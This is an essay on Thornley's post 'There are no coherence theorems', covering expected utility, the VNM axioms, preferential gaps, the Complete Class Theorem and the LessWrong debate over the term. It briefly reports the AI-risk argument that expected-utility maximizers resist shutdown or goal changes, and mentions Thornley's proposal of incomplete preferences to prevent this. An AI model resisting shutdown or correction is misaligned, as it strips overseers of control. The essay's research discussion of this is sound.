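# The terminology objection to Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems"

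## What the post claims and what the cited theorems say

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* is an essay on decision theory and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared on 20 February 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two sites that have hosted much of the debate about AI risk. Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, wrote it during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Thornley's LessWrong profile also lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute.

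For about fifteen years, writers on AI risk had appealed to "coherence theorems", which they said showed that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose something worse by its own standards. In "There are no coherence theorems", Thornley examined the theorems they cited and concluded that none of them proves this. Several readers objected that the title is false, because the term "coherence theorems" loosely covers a family of real theorems.

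The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility theory as an account of how to choose rationally when the outcomes of one's acts are uncertain. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. If each dollar adds one unit of utility, a fair coin flip for $10 has an expected utility of 5 and beats a sure $4.

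An agent is *representable* as an expected-utility maximizer if some assignment of utilities and probabilities reproduces all its preferences, whether or not the agent does this arithmetic. The dispute is about representability in this sense.

### The coherence argument

Thornley reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Theorems exist which state that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
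2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The best-known way to get an agent to pursue one is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with C, it pays a cent for B, another for A, and a third to get C back, so it ends up with what it had at the start, minus three cents.

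The essay targets the first step, Premise 1. The word "liable" makes this premise fairly weak. As Thornley explained in the comments, the version under attack is that every agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. That situation might never arise in practice, but Thornley did not rest the criticism on that possibility.

Writers who use the argument typically then predict that expected-utility maximizers will look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Thornley therefore treats it as a moderately important part of the case for existential risk from AI. Used this way, the argument is a forecast of what advanced systems will be like, whereas philosophers more often use money pumps to defend the norm that rational agents *ought* to satisfy certain axioms.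 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes this difference and reads Thornley as taking no position on the norm.

### The VNM axioms and preferential gaps

The theorem that people cite most often is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, the VNM theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent is representable as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

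- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then for any third lottery Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z. Mixing the same thing into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
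- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X mixed with a small enough chance of Z still beats Y, and Z mixed with a small enough chance of X still loses to Y.

If an agent violates an axiom, the theorem implies that no utility function represents its preferences. The theorem does not establish whether the agent also suffers for the violation, because it does not concern trades, losses or dominated strategies.

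Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between X and Y in two ways, only one of which is indifference, and that a small improvement to one option tells them apart. This is his reply to the argument that completeness is too trivial to need a defence because an agent faced with X and Y has to do something. On that argument, an agent that reliably takes one option prefers it, and an agent that wavers or flips a coin must be indifferent.

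An agent with no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills each will normally prefer the first once someone adds an eleventh bill to it. The agent was indifferent between the pots, so any improvement to one breaks the tie. An agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg need not make it prefer the egg. Thornley calls this second attitude a preferential gap. An agent with a gap still picks something when it has to, perhaps arbitrarily, but picking does not make it indifferent.

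A single utility function cannot represent this agent's preferences. It would have to assign numbers to the egg and the album. If the numbers differed, the agent would prefer the item with the higher number. If they were equal, the agent would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, because it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. But the agent has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar. Most formal work on incomplete preferences therefore doesn't use a single function. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), it has mostly represented these preferences by vectors or sets of utility functions.

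So Premise 1 requires a theorem showing that preferential gaps, among other things, lead to dominated strategies. The VNM theorem cannot show this because it assumes Completeness.

### Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey, Dutch books and Cox

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took as given, from preferences over acts whose outcomes depend on the actual state of the world. It assumes a longer list of axioms, which again includes Completeness and Transitivity. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function that together represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is similar but uses preferences over propositions instead of acts. Neither theorem includes a claim about dominated strategies. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls both of them,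 along with the VNM theorem, "coherence theorems" and adds that they hold "assuming some axioms" about preferences. This description is accurate, and it differs from Premise 1 on the point Thornley disputes, because it makes the theorems' conclusions conditional on the axioms.

Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. They concern credences, the agent's degrees of belief, which show up in the prices it would accept for bets. Suppose at most one of two teams, red and blue, can win a match, and an agent will buy or sell a $1 ticket on each team for 40 cents and a $1 ticket on "red or blue" for 90 cents. A bookmaker sells it the combined ticket and buys the two separate ones from it. The agent loses 10 cents whatever happens in the match, because the payouts cancel. The general result is that an agent can be made to lose for certain in this way if and only if its credences break the axioms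 of probability. A companion result for learning is that an agent avoids a sure loss only if it updates by conditionalization, which means adopting as its new credence the one it previously held conditional on the evidence.

Thornley objects that these results constrain beliefs but not preferences. An agent could satisfy every constraint they place on its beliefs and still violate Completeness or Independence. The set-up does assume something about preferences, since the agent must name one price at which it would either buy or sell each ticket. An agent with preferential gaps might well decline to do so.

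Cox's theorem is less relevant, because it involves no preferences and therefore no dominated choices. It assumes that real numbers measure how plausible an agent finds each proposition and that these numbers obey a few structural rules, such as that the plausibility of "not B" depends only on the plausibility of B. It follows that the numbers are probabilities, up to a change of scale.

Two other works do start from the avoidance of losses. Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which Thornley takes to be the original source of Premise 1, sets out to derive the VNM theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks Completeness and Continuity. Because he overlooks Completeness, he treats the absence of preference cycles as if it were full Transitivity, which is a stronger condition. For choice under known probabilities,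 he relies on a 1987 argument by Green that assumes every VNM axiom except Independence.

Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* is much more careful and gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. But the pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so the case for the four axioms depends heavily on the pump for Completeness. That pump depends on how an agent with preferential gaps would choose at each step, and no theorem establishes how it would.

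### The Complete Class Theorem

The Complete Class Theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald, comes closest to Premise 1 because it directly links dominance to expected utility. It concerns a set of possible states of the world and a set of policies, which are rules that select an action for each observation the agent might make. Each policy has some utility in each state. As Thornley states the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under a probability distribution that gives every state positive probability.

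The proof for finitely many states is short and geometrical. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives it in terms of losses, and reversing the signs gives the same proof in terms of utilities. With n states, each policy corresponds to a point (u₁, …, uₙ) in n-dimensional space, where uᵢ is the policy's utility in state i. Assume that the set of available points is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members.

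Suppose u* is an undominated point. We can enlarge the set by adding every point that some available point matches or beats in all states. The enlarged set is still convex, and u* lies on its edge, since otherwise some available policy would do better in every state. By a standard result about convex sets, there is a flat surface (a straight line, if there are two states) that touches the enlarged set at u* and has the whole set on one side. This means there are weights w₁ to wₙ, not all zero, for which the sum w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ is at least as large at u* as anywhere else in the enlarged set. No weight is negative, because lowering u* only in a state with a negative weight would increase the sum, and the lowered point would still be in the enlarged set. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities and the sum into expected utility, which u* maximizes.

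Conversely, a policy that dominates yours does better in at least one state and worse in none, so it has higher expected utility, provided that state has positive probability.

Thornley's wording needs a small repair because of that proviso. The proof above guarantees only that some distribution exists, and Polson and Zantedeschi point out that it may give certain states probability zero. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a coin will land heads, and the loss is (1−p)² on heads and p² on tails. Announcing 0 is undominated, because every other forecast does worse on tails. But a forecaster who gives heads any positive probability q does best to announce q, so announcing 0 is optimal only for someone who is certain of tails.

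Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, quote a version with positive probabilities throughout, for problems with finitely many states in which every policy is a mixture of policies from a finite list. They explain that beyond the finite case, the classical theorems need strong compactness and continuity assumptions, and some undominated policies don't maximize expected utility under any ordinary probability distribution. Their own theorem drops those assumptions by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, but it still requires numerical losses and a convex set of policies.

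These last two requirements matter far more to the coherence argument than the zeros do. The theorem can represent a policy only if the policy has one number in each state. Any two numbers can be compared, so within each state the agent must prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. The theorem therefore assumes a complete ranking of outcomes, on a scale fine enough for weighted sums to make sense. It does not assume that the agent can already rank whole policies, and dominance alone leaves many pairs of policies unranked. But if one policy delivers the egg and another the album, and the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, no pair of numbers can represent its preferences. This is Thornley's central criticism. The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that agents with other preferences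 pursue dominated strategies.

The theorem also assumes convexity, which Thornley's summary leaves out. A commenter pointed this out in a 2024 discussion on the same site, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* In the example, a coin lands heads with probability q, and an agent can bet one dollar on heads, bet one dollar on tails, or pass. A winning bet returns three dollars, and utility is linear in dollars.

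| Choice | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +2 | −1 | 3q − 1 |
| Tails | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3q |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads or Tails, at random with equal chances | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

Passing is undominated among the three plain options, since each bet loses a dollar in one of the two states. But passing does not maximize expected utility under any probability distribution. The expected utilities of the two bets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more for every q. The theorem's conclusion fails because three isolated points do not form a convex set.

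The last row restores it, because choosing between the bets at random yields 0.5 in expectation in both states, which dominates passing. Any mixture that bets on heads with a probability between one third and two thirds also dominates passing. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a case in which a strategy is never a best response although no single strategy dominates it, and notes that this changes once players can mix strategies. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) cites the exact result as a lemma of Wald and Pearce: an action is never a best response if and only if some mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

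Whether it is harmless to allow mixing depends on what the theorem is meant to show. In each state, the agent that randomizes either wins two dollars or loses one. It gains half a dollar, and so does better than passing, only on average over its own random choice. If the result of the randomizing device counts as part of the state of the world, there are four states, and the mixture loses a dollar in two of them, so it no longer dominates passing.

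One reply in the 2024 discussion was that the reasoning is less circular than it looks, because the chances in the agent's own randomizing device are distinct from the probabilities about the world that the theorem derives. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a way to derive probabilities, but it does not support Premise 1, which covers every agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, including agents that do not value their own gambles at the average.

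## The objection that the term names a family of real theorems

Within hours of publication, commenters disputed the title. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "just straightforwardly wrong". He argued that the theorems Thornley examines are real and plainly bear on agents that act with a certain kind of coherence. Critics can argue that the assumptions fail for AI systems, he said, but that doesn't mean there are no coherence theorems.

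Habryka compared the case to voting theory. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Someone could define "voting impossibility theorems" as theorems implying that every voting system must make certain trade-offs. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply this, so that person could publish "There are no voting impossibility theorems" and accuse everyone who has used the phrase of making an error. Habryka thought people who work on these theorems would be justifiably annoyed.

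Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that this imaginary critic would be partly right. Arrow's theorem does not cover approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and its generalizations do not cover some methods that pick the winner by lottery. If someone claimed that a deep fact about elections dooms every voting system, it would be reasonable to ask whether the theorem's assumptions hold. Habryka answered that he had chosen the example because of such gaps. He thought the useful response was to write about the gaps without denying that the theorem exists.

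Ben Pace, also of LessWrong, made the same point about language in general, arguing that when a theorem turns out to apply less widely than people thought, they should not redefine words so that the theorem no longer exists. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch, asked of the VNM theorem, "How... could it not be a coherence theorem?" The theorem shows that any agent with four intuitive properties can be represented as a utility maximizer, and Sevilla considered that important for understanding agency even if one quibbles with the properties.

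Adele Lopez defined coherence theorems loosely, as results showing that an agent that follows certain principles will have a certain property. Lopez thought such results useful in two ways. If the principles seem good, we can expect the property, and if the property seems too strong, we have reason to give up one of the principles. Thornley's essay fits the second use well, since he doubts that advanced agents must be representable as expected-utility maximizers and identifies Completeness as the weak principle.

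Thornley replied that he had defined the term in the post's second sentence, that the full claim was too long for a title, and that he had not expected anyone to read him as denying that the VNM theorem exists. Another commenter, David Johnston, suggested "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination", which is short enough for a title and is a claim Thornley also defends.

### How earlier writers used the term

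Thornley first defended his definition by saying that he had taken it from earlier authors. Habryka asked which ones, since a web search for the definition had turned up only Thornley's post. Thornley pointed to his appendix, which quotes fourteen papers and posts, and said that his usage "seems standard", at least in online discussions.

Some of the quotations state Premise 1 almost exactly and credit it to a theorem. Omohundro wrote in 2007 that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities only if some utility function represents its preferences and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he attributed much the same claim to the expected utility theorem of microeconomics, though that theorem does not involve vulnerabilities. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, named the Complete Class Theorem and Savage's theorem and summarized such theorems, "roughly",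 as the claim that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some probabilistic model or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner" (that is, pursues a dominated strategy). Savage's theorem does not establish this claim, and the Complete Class Theorem establishes it only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Other quotations are looser. The entry "Coherence theorems" on Arbital, an explanatory website that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, covers any theorem on which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way X, "or else penalty Y happens". This definition leaves X and Y open, so it does not commit anyone to Premise 1. The entry's examples are looser still, because they include the VNM theorem and Cox's theorem, neither of which involves a penalty. *Money-pumping: the axiomatic approach* fits poorly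 for a different reason. Its summary says that money pumps threaten an agent "only to the extent" that it departs from the VNM axioms. Read literally, this means that agents that satisfy the axioms are safe, which is the converse of Premise 1. The next sentence, that using other decision theories is bad for your wealth, is closer to the claim Thornley attacks.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, wrote that agents that do not maximize expected utility will make strictly worse choices by their own lights, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". One commenter cited this qualification as evidence that Grace knew the limits of the argument, but it does not distinguish her claim from Premise 1, which also allows that the damaging situation might never arise. A better defence is that she was writing about coherence *arguments*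 and did not attribute the claim to a theorem. She also noted, when reconstructing the old argument, that she was making no claim about her own beliefs.

The most influential source is Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which introduced many readers to the phrase "a large family of coherence theorems". Lopez preferred its formula to Thornley's definition. Under that formula, any agent that avoids harming itself in some sense X counts as having some "coherence property Y". This is as unspecific as the Arbital entry, but elsewhere in the essay Yudkowsky specifies X and Y. He writes that if no expected utilities fit a pattern of choices, then by "the general idea behind coherence theorems" we ought to be able to show that the pattern corresponds to a dominated strategy. So he uses the loose formula to support something very close to Premise 1.

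Yudkowsky's wording also suggests a distinction that not all the objectors observed. A *representation* theorem, such as the VNM theorem, identifies which preferences a utility function can describe. A *coherence* theorem, on the stricter usage, links inconsistency to some kind of self-inflicted loss. Yudkowsky's examples of "professional-grade" coherence theorems are Cox's theorem and the Complete Class Theorem. Wentworth contrasts the primary coherence theorems with the VNM theorem, chiefly because they derive probabilities while the VNM theorem assumes them. On the stricter usage, Sevilla's example would fall outside the family or at its edge. So would Cox's theorem, even though Yudkowsky chose it as an example, because it involves no loss.

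On a fair reading, about ten of the fourteen works claim that agents who do not maximize expected utility are open to some such loss, and roughly half of those attribute the claim to theorems. This is good evidence that Thornley did not invent the error he criticizes, but weaker evidence about what the term means. Wentworth was describing what he took certain theorems to show, and those theorems exist even if he described them wrongly. The right correction would be that they do not show what he said, but Thornley's title comes closer to saying that the theorems do not exist.

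### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's second reply, which he considered more important, does not depend on what earlier authors meant. "Reserve the term 'coherence theorems' for whatever you like", he wrote, arguing that Premise 1 would still be false. He told Lopez that however one fills in X and Y in Yudkowsky's formula, either no theorem of that form exists or the theorems that do exist cannot play their part in the coherence argument.

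The theorems discussed so far bear this out.

| What the agent avoids | What follows | Is there such a theorem? | Is it enough for the argument's conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets that lose for certain | Its credences obey the axioms of probability | Yes | No, since this leaves its preferences open |
| Paying to trade around a cycle | Its strict preferences contain no cycle | Yes, if its prices stay fixed | No, since it may still have preferential gaps |
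| Dominated policies, given complete and transitive preferences | It is representable as maximizing expected utility | Yes, given numerical utilities and a convex set of policies | Only if advanced agents will meet these conditions |
| Dominated strategies, with nothing else assumed | It is representable as maximizing expected utility | No | Yes |

Only the last row would support the inference from "advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies" to "advanced agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility".

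Lopez replied that this is "totally fine", because "coherence theorems" names a rough category, and the definition of a category should not guarantee that every argument built on its members is valid. Lopez is right about definitions. The definition of "vaccine", for example, does not need to make every argument for a vaccination policy sound. But Thornley was criticizing an argument, and an argument can fail even if one of its terms has a good loose meaning. He replied that it is not fine if every reading of a premise makes it either false or unable to support the conclusion.

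The third row describes a way out. A defender can use the Complete Class Theorem, which exists on any definition, and add a separate premise that advanced agents will have complete and transitive preferences. This argument may be a good one, but the defender must support the added premise with something other than the theorem. Sempere suggested a weaker repair, on which the theorems "strongly hint" that future AI systems will maximize utility and some further consideration makes this highly probable. He said that spelling out this consideration in detail would deflate most of Thornley's criticisms. The dilemma therefore defeats an appeal to theorems alone, but not an argument that uses a theorem as one of its parts.

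### The exchange with Rohin Shah

The most careful version of the objection came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, who debated the point with Thornley on the EA Forum from 21 to 23 February 2023. Shah had argued in an earlier post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, that the coherence argument does not establish that AI systems will pursue goals. But Thornley's appendix also quotes that post, because Shah wrote there that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy".

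Shah began by calling Thornley's contrast between theorems and money-pump arguments confused. Thornley had written that theorems can be proved without "substantive assumptions", while money-pump arguments need assumptions that may well be false. Shah replied that theorems typically have the form "Suppose X, then Y", where X is an assumption. The VNM theorem, for instance, assumes its four axioms. Shah held that theorems differ from arguments in allowing only formal rules of inference between premises and conclusion.

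Thornley replied that X is an *antecedent*, the "if" part of a conditional. For example, to prove "If James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried," one may suppose that James is a bachelor and deduce that he is unmarried. The conditional itself does not depend on that supposition, and it is true even if James has a wife. Logicians say that the proof has *discharged* the assumption. On this account, a theorem is anything one can prove with no undischarged assumptions.

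This is logically correct, but it supports Thornley's case less than his post suggests. Anyone can turn a valid argument with explicit premises into a theorem by making the premises the antecedent of a conditional. If Gustafsson's money pump for Completeness is valid, then "if these principles about rational choice are true, rational agents have complete preferences" is a theorem too. The label "theorem" or "argument" is therefore little guide to how much a result should persuade us. That depends on which antecedents the result needs and whether advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

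Shah also supplied a small theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that, for any current world and any proposed alternative in a set of possible worlds, names the amount it would pay to switch. Suppose nobody can money-pump this agent, meaning that no series of paid switches brings it back to the world where it started. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it would not pay to move from world 3 to world 1, because the three paid switches together would be a money pump.

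This result derives a constraint on preferences from "no money pumps", so it seems to be just what Thornley said did not exist. Shah pointed out several assumptions in the set-up. The agent names a price for every pair of worlds, which in his view assumes completeness, and the prices do not change over time. One might also object to the "no money pumps" condition itself, since there may be nobody around to run the pump.

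Thornley accepted that this was a theorem and that Shah could call it a coherence theorem if he liked. But it shows only that the agent's preferences are *acyclic*, meaning they never lead in a circle. An agent must meet much stronger conditions to be representable as an expected-utility maximizer. The agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album has acyclic preferences, but no utility function represents them.

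Shah said he now understood the definition. A coherence theorem in Thornley's narrow sense must rely only on antecedents of the form "no dominated strategies" and conclude that a utility function represents the agent. Shah agreed that there are no such theorems, but he still considered the definition "pretty weird" and the title a poor way to teach or persuade.

He then proposed a statement that both could accept: if an agent has complete, transitive preferences and does not pursue dominated strategies, it must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Thornley agreed, and neither mentioned the further conditions in the table's third row. Shah thought that a money-pump theorem like his own could justify the transitivity condition, leaving completeness as the only difference from Premise 1. Thornley objected that ruling out cycles does not establish full Transitivity, and that Gustafsson's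 money pump for Transitivity needs Completeness. Shah replied that this did not affect his conclusion because he was already assuming complete preferences, and Thornley accepted this.

### Ordinary summary or serious error

By 22 February, both men said they agreed on the object-level facts, but they still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving out "complete and transitive".

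Shah argued that translating mathematics into English always loses information. Many of a theorem's assumptions are hidden in definitions or in the types of a function's inputs and outputs, and a writer has to decide which ones a given audience needs. He therefore thought it unreasonable to fault an English summary for not listing every assumption. He said he would have been much more sympathetic to advice to highlight Completeness, though he would himself advise writers to argue for, or openly assume, the claim that the AI has goals or preferences at all. Thornley answered that the translation is easy in this case. He said that writers who had the Complete Class Theorem in mind needed only to add the words "complete, transitive preferences", and that they would probably not have cited Cox or Savage.

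Shah's own standard supports Thornley here. Shah said that a summary should include "any antecedents that the reader may not agree with", and readers of the thread disagreed sharply about completeness. Habryka found it "quite reasonable". Jan Kulveit, another commenter, called it "crazy", arguing that real agents have limited resources and must use some of them to process every bit of information. Omohundro, moreover, was presenting a derivation, not a summary, and a missing axiom leaves a gap in a derivation. Wentworth's "roughly" is easier to excuse as shorthand.

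Shah and Thornley also disagreed about Thornley's charge that the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Shah believed that his earlier post had made the same conceptual point, under the heading that no coherence argument requires you to have preferences. Thornley thought Shah's points were good, but said he had seen nobody explicitly state that Premise 1 was false. Readers could have inferred that it was false from earlier work. Shah, Wentworth and others had argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. No utility function represents such agents, so no theorem can show that all agents who can't be represented by a utility function are vulnerable to dominated strategies. This inference seems to have been easy to miss. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth described a way for agents with incomplete preferences to avoid a money pump, yet his summary of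 the coherence theorems leaves no room for such agents.

Another defence was that the mistake is harmless. One LessWrong commenter agreed that writers should be more careful when they cite the VNM theorem, but thought they had built the right intuition, that expected-utility maximizers may be a simple, natural subset of possible agents and that a search for the most powerful agent would probably end up close to one. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it concerns what training and selection tend to produce, which none of the cited theorems addresses. The mistake also matters in practice, because anyone who accepts Premise 1 as a theorem will conclude that an AI with incomplete preferences must be defective, and will have no reason to consider building one. Thornley has since proposed such preferences as a way to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

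The broad usage has continued alongside the narrow one. In June 2024, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* summarized Thornley's conclusion by writing out the missing theorem in full, which avoids the dispute over the name. Two months later, Wentworth and David Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which LessWrong lists directly below Thornley's post on its page about coherence arguments. Their theorem concerns agents in a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. It assumes that the agent's behaviour reveals complete preferences, so it is a coherence theorem in the broad sense but not a counterexample to Thornley's claim.

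A LessWrong commenter found a gap in the post that has nothing to do with terminology. Even if none of the cited theorems establishes Premise 1, someone might prove it later. Thornley replied that the general claim is "provably false", because agents with incomplete preferences can follow a policy that keeps them from ever pursuing a dominated strategy. If he is right, no theorem of the narrow kind is possible. When Habryka asked for a concrete case in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences without seeming "very dumb", Thornley's answer at the time was "Working on it."

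## Whether incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices

Thornley claims that Premise 1 is provably false, whatever people call the existing theorems. This claim depends on whether agents with preferential gaps can always avoid dominated strategies. If they cannot, someone might still prove Premise 1, and earlier writers' only mistake would be citing the wrong theorems.

### The two-step money pump

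The test case is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, later analysed. Let A be the Fabergé egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has preferential gaps between A and B and between A− and B. It starts with the egg and knows in advance that it will face up to two choices:

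1. Keep A, or give it up and go on to step 2.
2. Take B or A−.

The agent doesn't prefer the egg (A) to the album (B), so it may go on to step 2. There it doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar (A−), so it may take A−. It then has the egg it started with and a dollar less, so it has followed a dominated strategy. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would avoid this, because it would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar.

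The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't require it, because the agent could keep A at step 1 or take B at step 2 without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and considers it an implausible way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up having only swapped an album for an egg.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has turned down A will therefore refuse A− at step 2 and take B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it does not prefer A− to B.

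The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can use backward induction (predicting its later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down A at step 1 and now has to choose between P and Q, and that the policy makes it act against a preference. Then the policy must rule out P, because the agent prefers A to P, and leave only Q, although the agent prefers P to Q. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to Q, so both remaining options are worse than A. But the agent knew at step 1 what step 2 would offer and could foresee this result. It would have kept A, so it would never have faced this choice.

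The assumption of advance knowledge is a smaller concession than it may seem, because without it, agents with complete preferences can also end up with less than they could have had. In Thornley's example, an agent passes up A because it expects a later choice between A− and something better than A. The later choice turns out to be between A− and something even worse, so the agent takes A−. It ends up with less because its belief was false, even if nothing is wrong with its preferences.

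Chance events did require a change to the policy. A commenter described an agent that turns down X for a gamble it prefers to X. The gamble goes badly, and someone then offers the agent X−, which is slightly worse than X but better than what the agent now has. The policy as first stated rules out taking X−, which seems irrational. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

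Thornley says that his proof is easy to extend to longer sequences, but the policy's wording means that this takes some care. Suppose the agent turns down A, then turns down a second good, C, and then has to choose between P, which is worse than A, and Q, which is worse than C. The policy rules out both. To avoid this, the agent must apply the policy when it predicts its own later choices. It will then see, before turning down C, that it would refuse P and be left with Q, so it will take C.

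The other problem is that the agent can miss gains. Wentworth's simpler rule, from *Why Subagents?*, is to trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. Thornley points out that this rule blocks the two-step pump but fails if step 2 offers the album (B) or A+, the egg plus a dollar. The agent never trades the egg (A) for the album, so it never gets the chance to trade the album for A+. Thornley's own policy, as worded, can miss the same gain because it applies only to options the agent turned down earlier, so it does not stop the agent from keeping the egg at step 1.

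An agent can avoid both problems by choosing at the start which outcome to aim for. If there are finitely many reachable outcomes and its strict preferences are transitive, there is at least one outcome to which it prefers no other. An agent that picks such an outcome and sticks to its plan cannot end up with something worse than it could have had. It also never acts against a preference along the way, because it prefers no reachable outcome to the one it picked. With chance events, the same reasoning applies to whole plans, provided that the agent's preferences satisfy Independence. If it would prefer a different continuation after a chance event, it would have preferred a plan with that continuation from the start. So agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, and Premise 1 is false, although the policy must be combined with a forward-looking rule to show this.

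### Yudkowsky's counterexample

Most objectors in the terminology dispute did not defend Premise 1, but Yudkowsky came much closer. He said Thornley had overlooked the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems, and he offered to supply the missing theorem himself. For Transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. For Completeness, he would swap any two goods the agent could not compare, in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. He wrote that the agent should not object, since "you've got no preference one way or the other." He argued that adding the Complete Class Theorem, which covers agents with complete and transitive preferences, would yield a coherence theorem and falsify the post's thesis.

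The proposed swaps repeat the two-step pump, and Thornley replied that an agent following his policy would refuse the second swap. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that an agent will accept any trade it has no preference against, but an agent with no preference between B and A− can still turn down A− every time. One commenter added that indifference might be a reason not to object to a swap, but that an agent that cannot compare two goods may well object, for example by keeping what it has.

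Yudkowsky then asked how this avoids the Complete Class Theorem, adding that "we care about domination, not representability". Thornley answered that the theorem's proof requires complete preferences. Yudkowsky compared this to pointing to a rock and saying that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong limiting case, since one can represent it as indifferent between all options, and indifference is compatible with Completeness. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's worry that an agent might escape domination only by wanting very little.

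The thread also contained a better argument for Yudkowsky's side, that an agent is dominated if it forgoes free money, even if nobody pumps money out of it. Thornley's definition of a dominated strategy implies the same. This happens with A+ at step 2, where Wentworth's rule fails and Thornley's policy needs its companion. An agent that chooses its destination at the start will end up with A+ or the album, and it prefers none of the available options to either. Gaps in an agent's preferences also don't make it turn down every bargain. A commenter noted that an agent that cannot compare an apple with a banana may still gladly give up the apple for a banana and $10,000.

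Yudkowsky also wanted to see something the agent actually does that is "incoherent yet not dominated". Thornley offered only the abstract pattern of A, A− and B, and he expected that this would not satisfy him. Another commenter suggested an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it contains more of one fruit and no less of the other. Such an agent could behave as follows:

- Given a choice between two apples with two bananas and one apple with four bananas, it takes the two apples and two bananas.
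- Offered the other basket in exchange, it accepts, and now has one apple and four bananas.
- Offered three apples and two bananas for these, it declines.

No utility function over baskets fits these choices. To fit the first two choices, it would have to give both baskets the same value. The basket with three apples and two bananas adds an apple to one of them, so it would be worth more than either, and the agent should have accepted it. But the agent has not pursued a dominated strategy, because both baskets it gave up contain fewer bananas than the one it kept.

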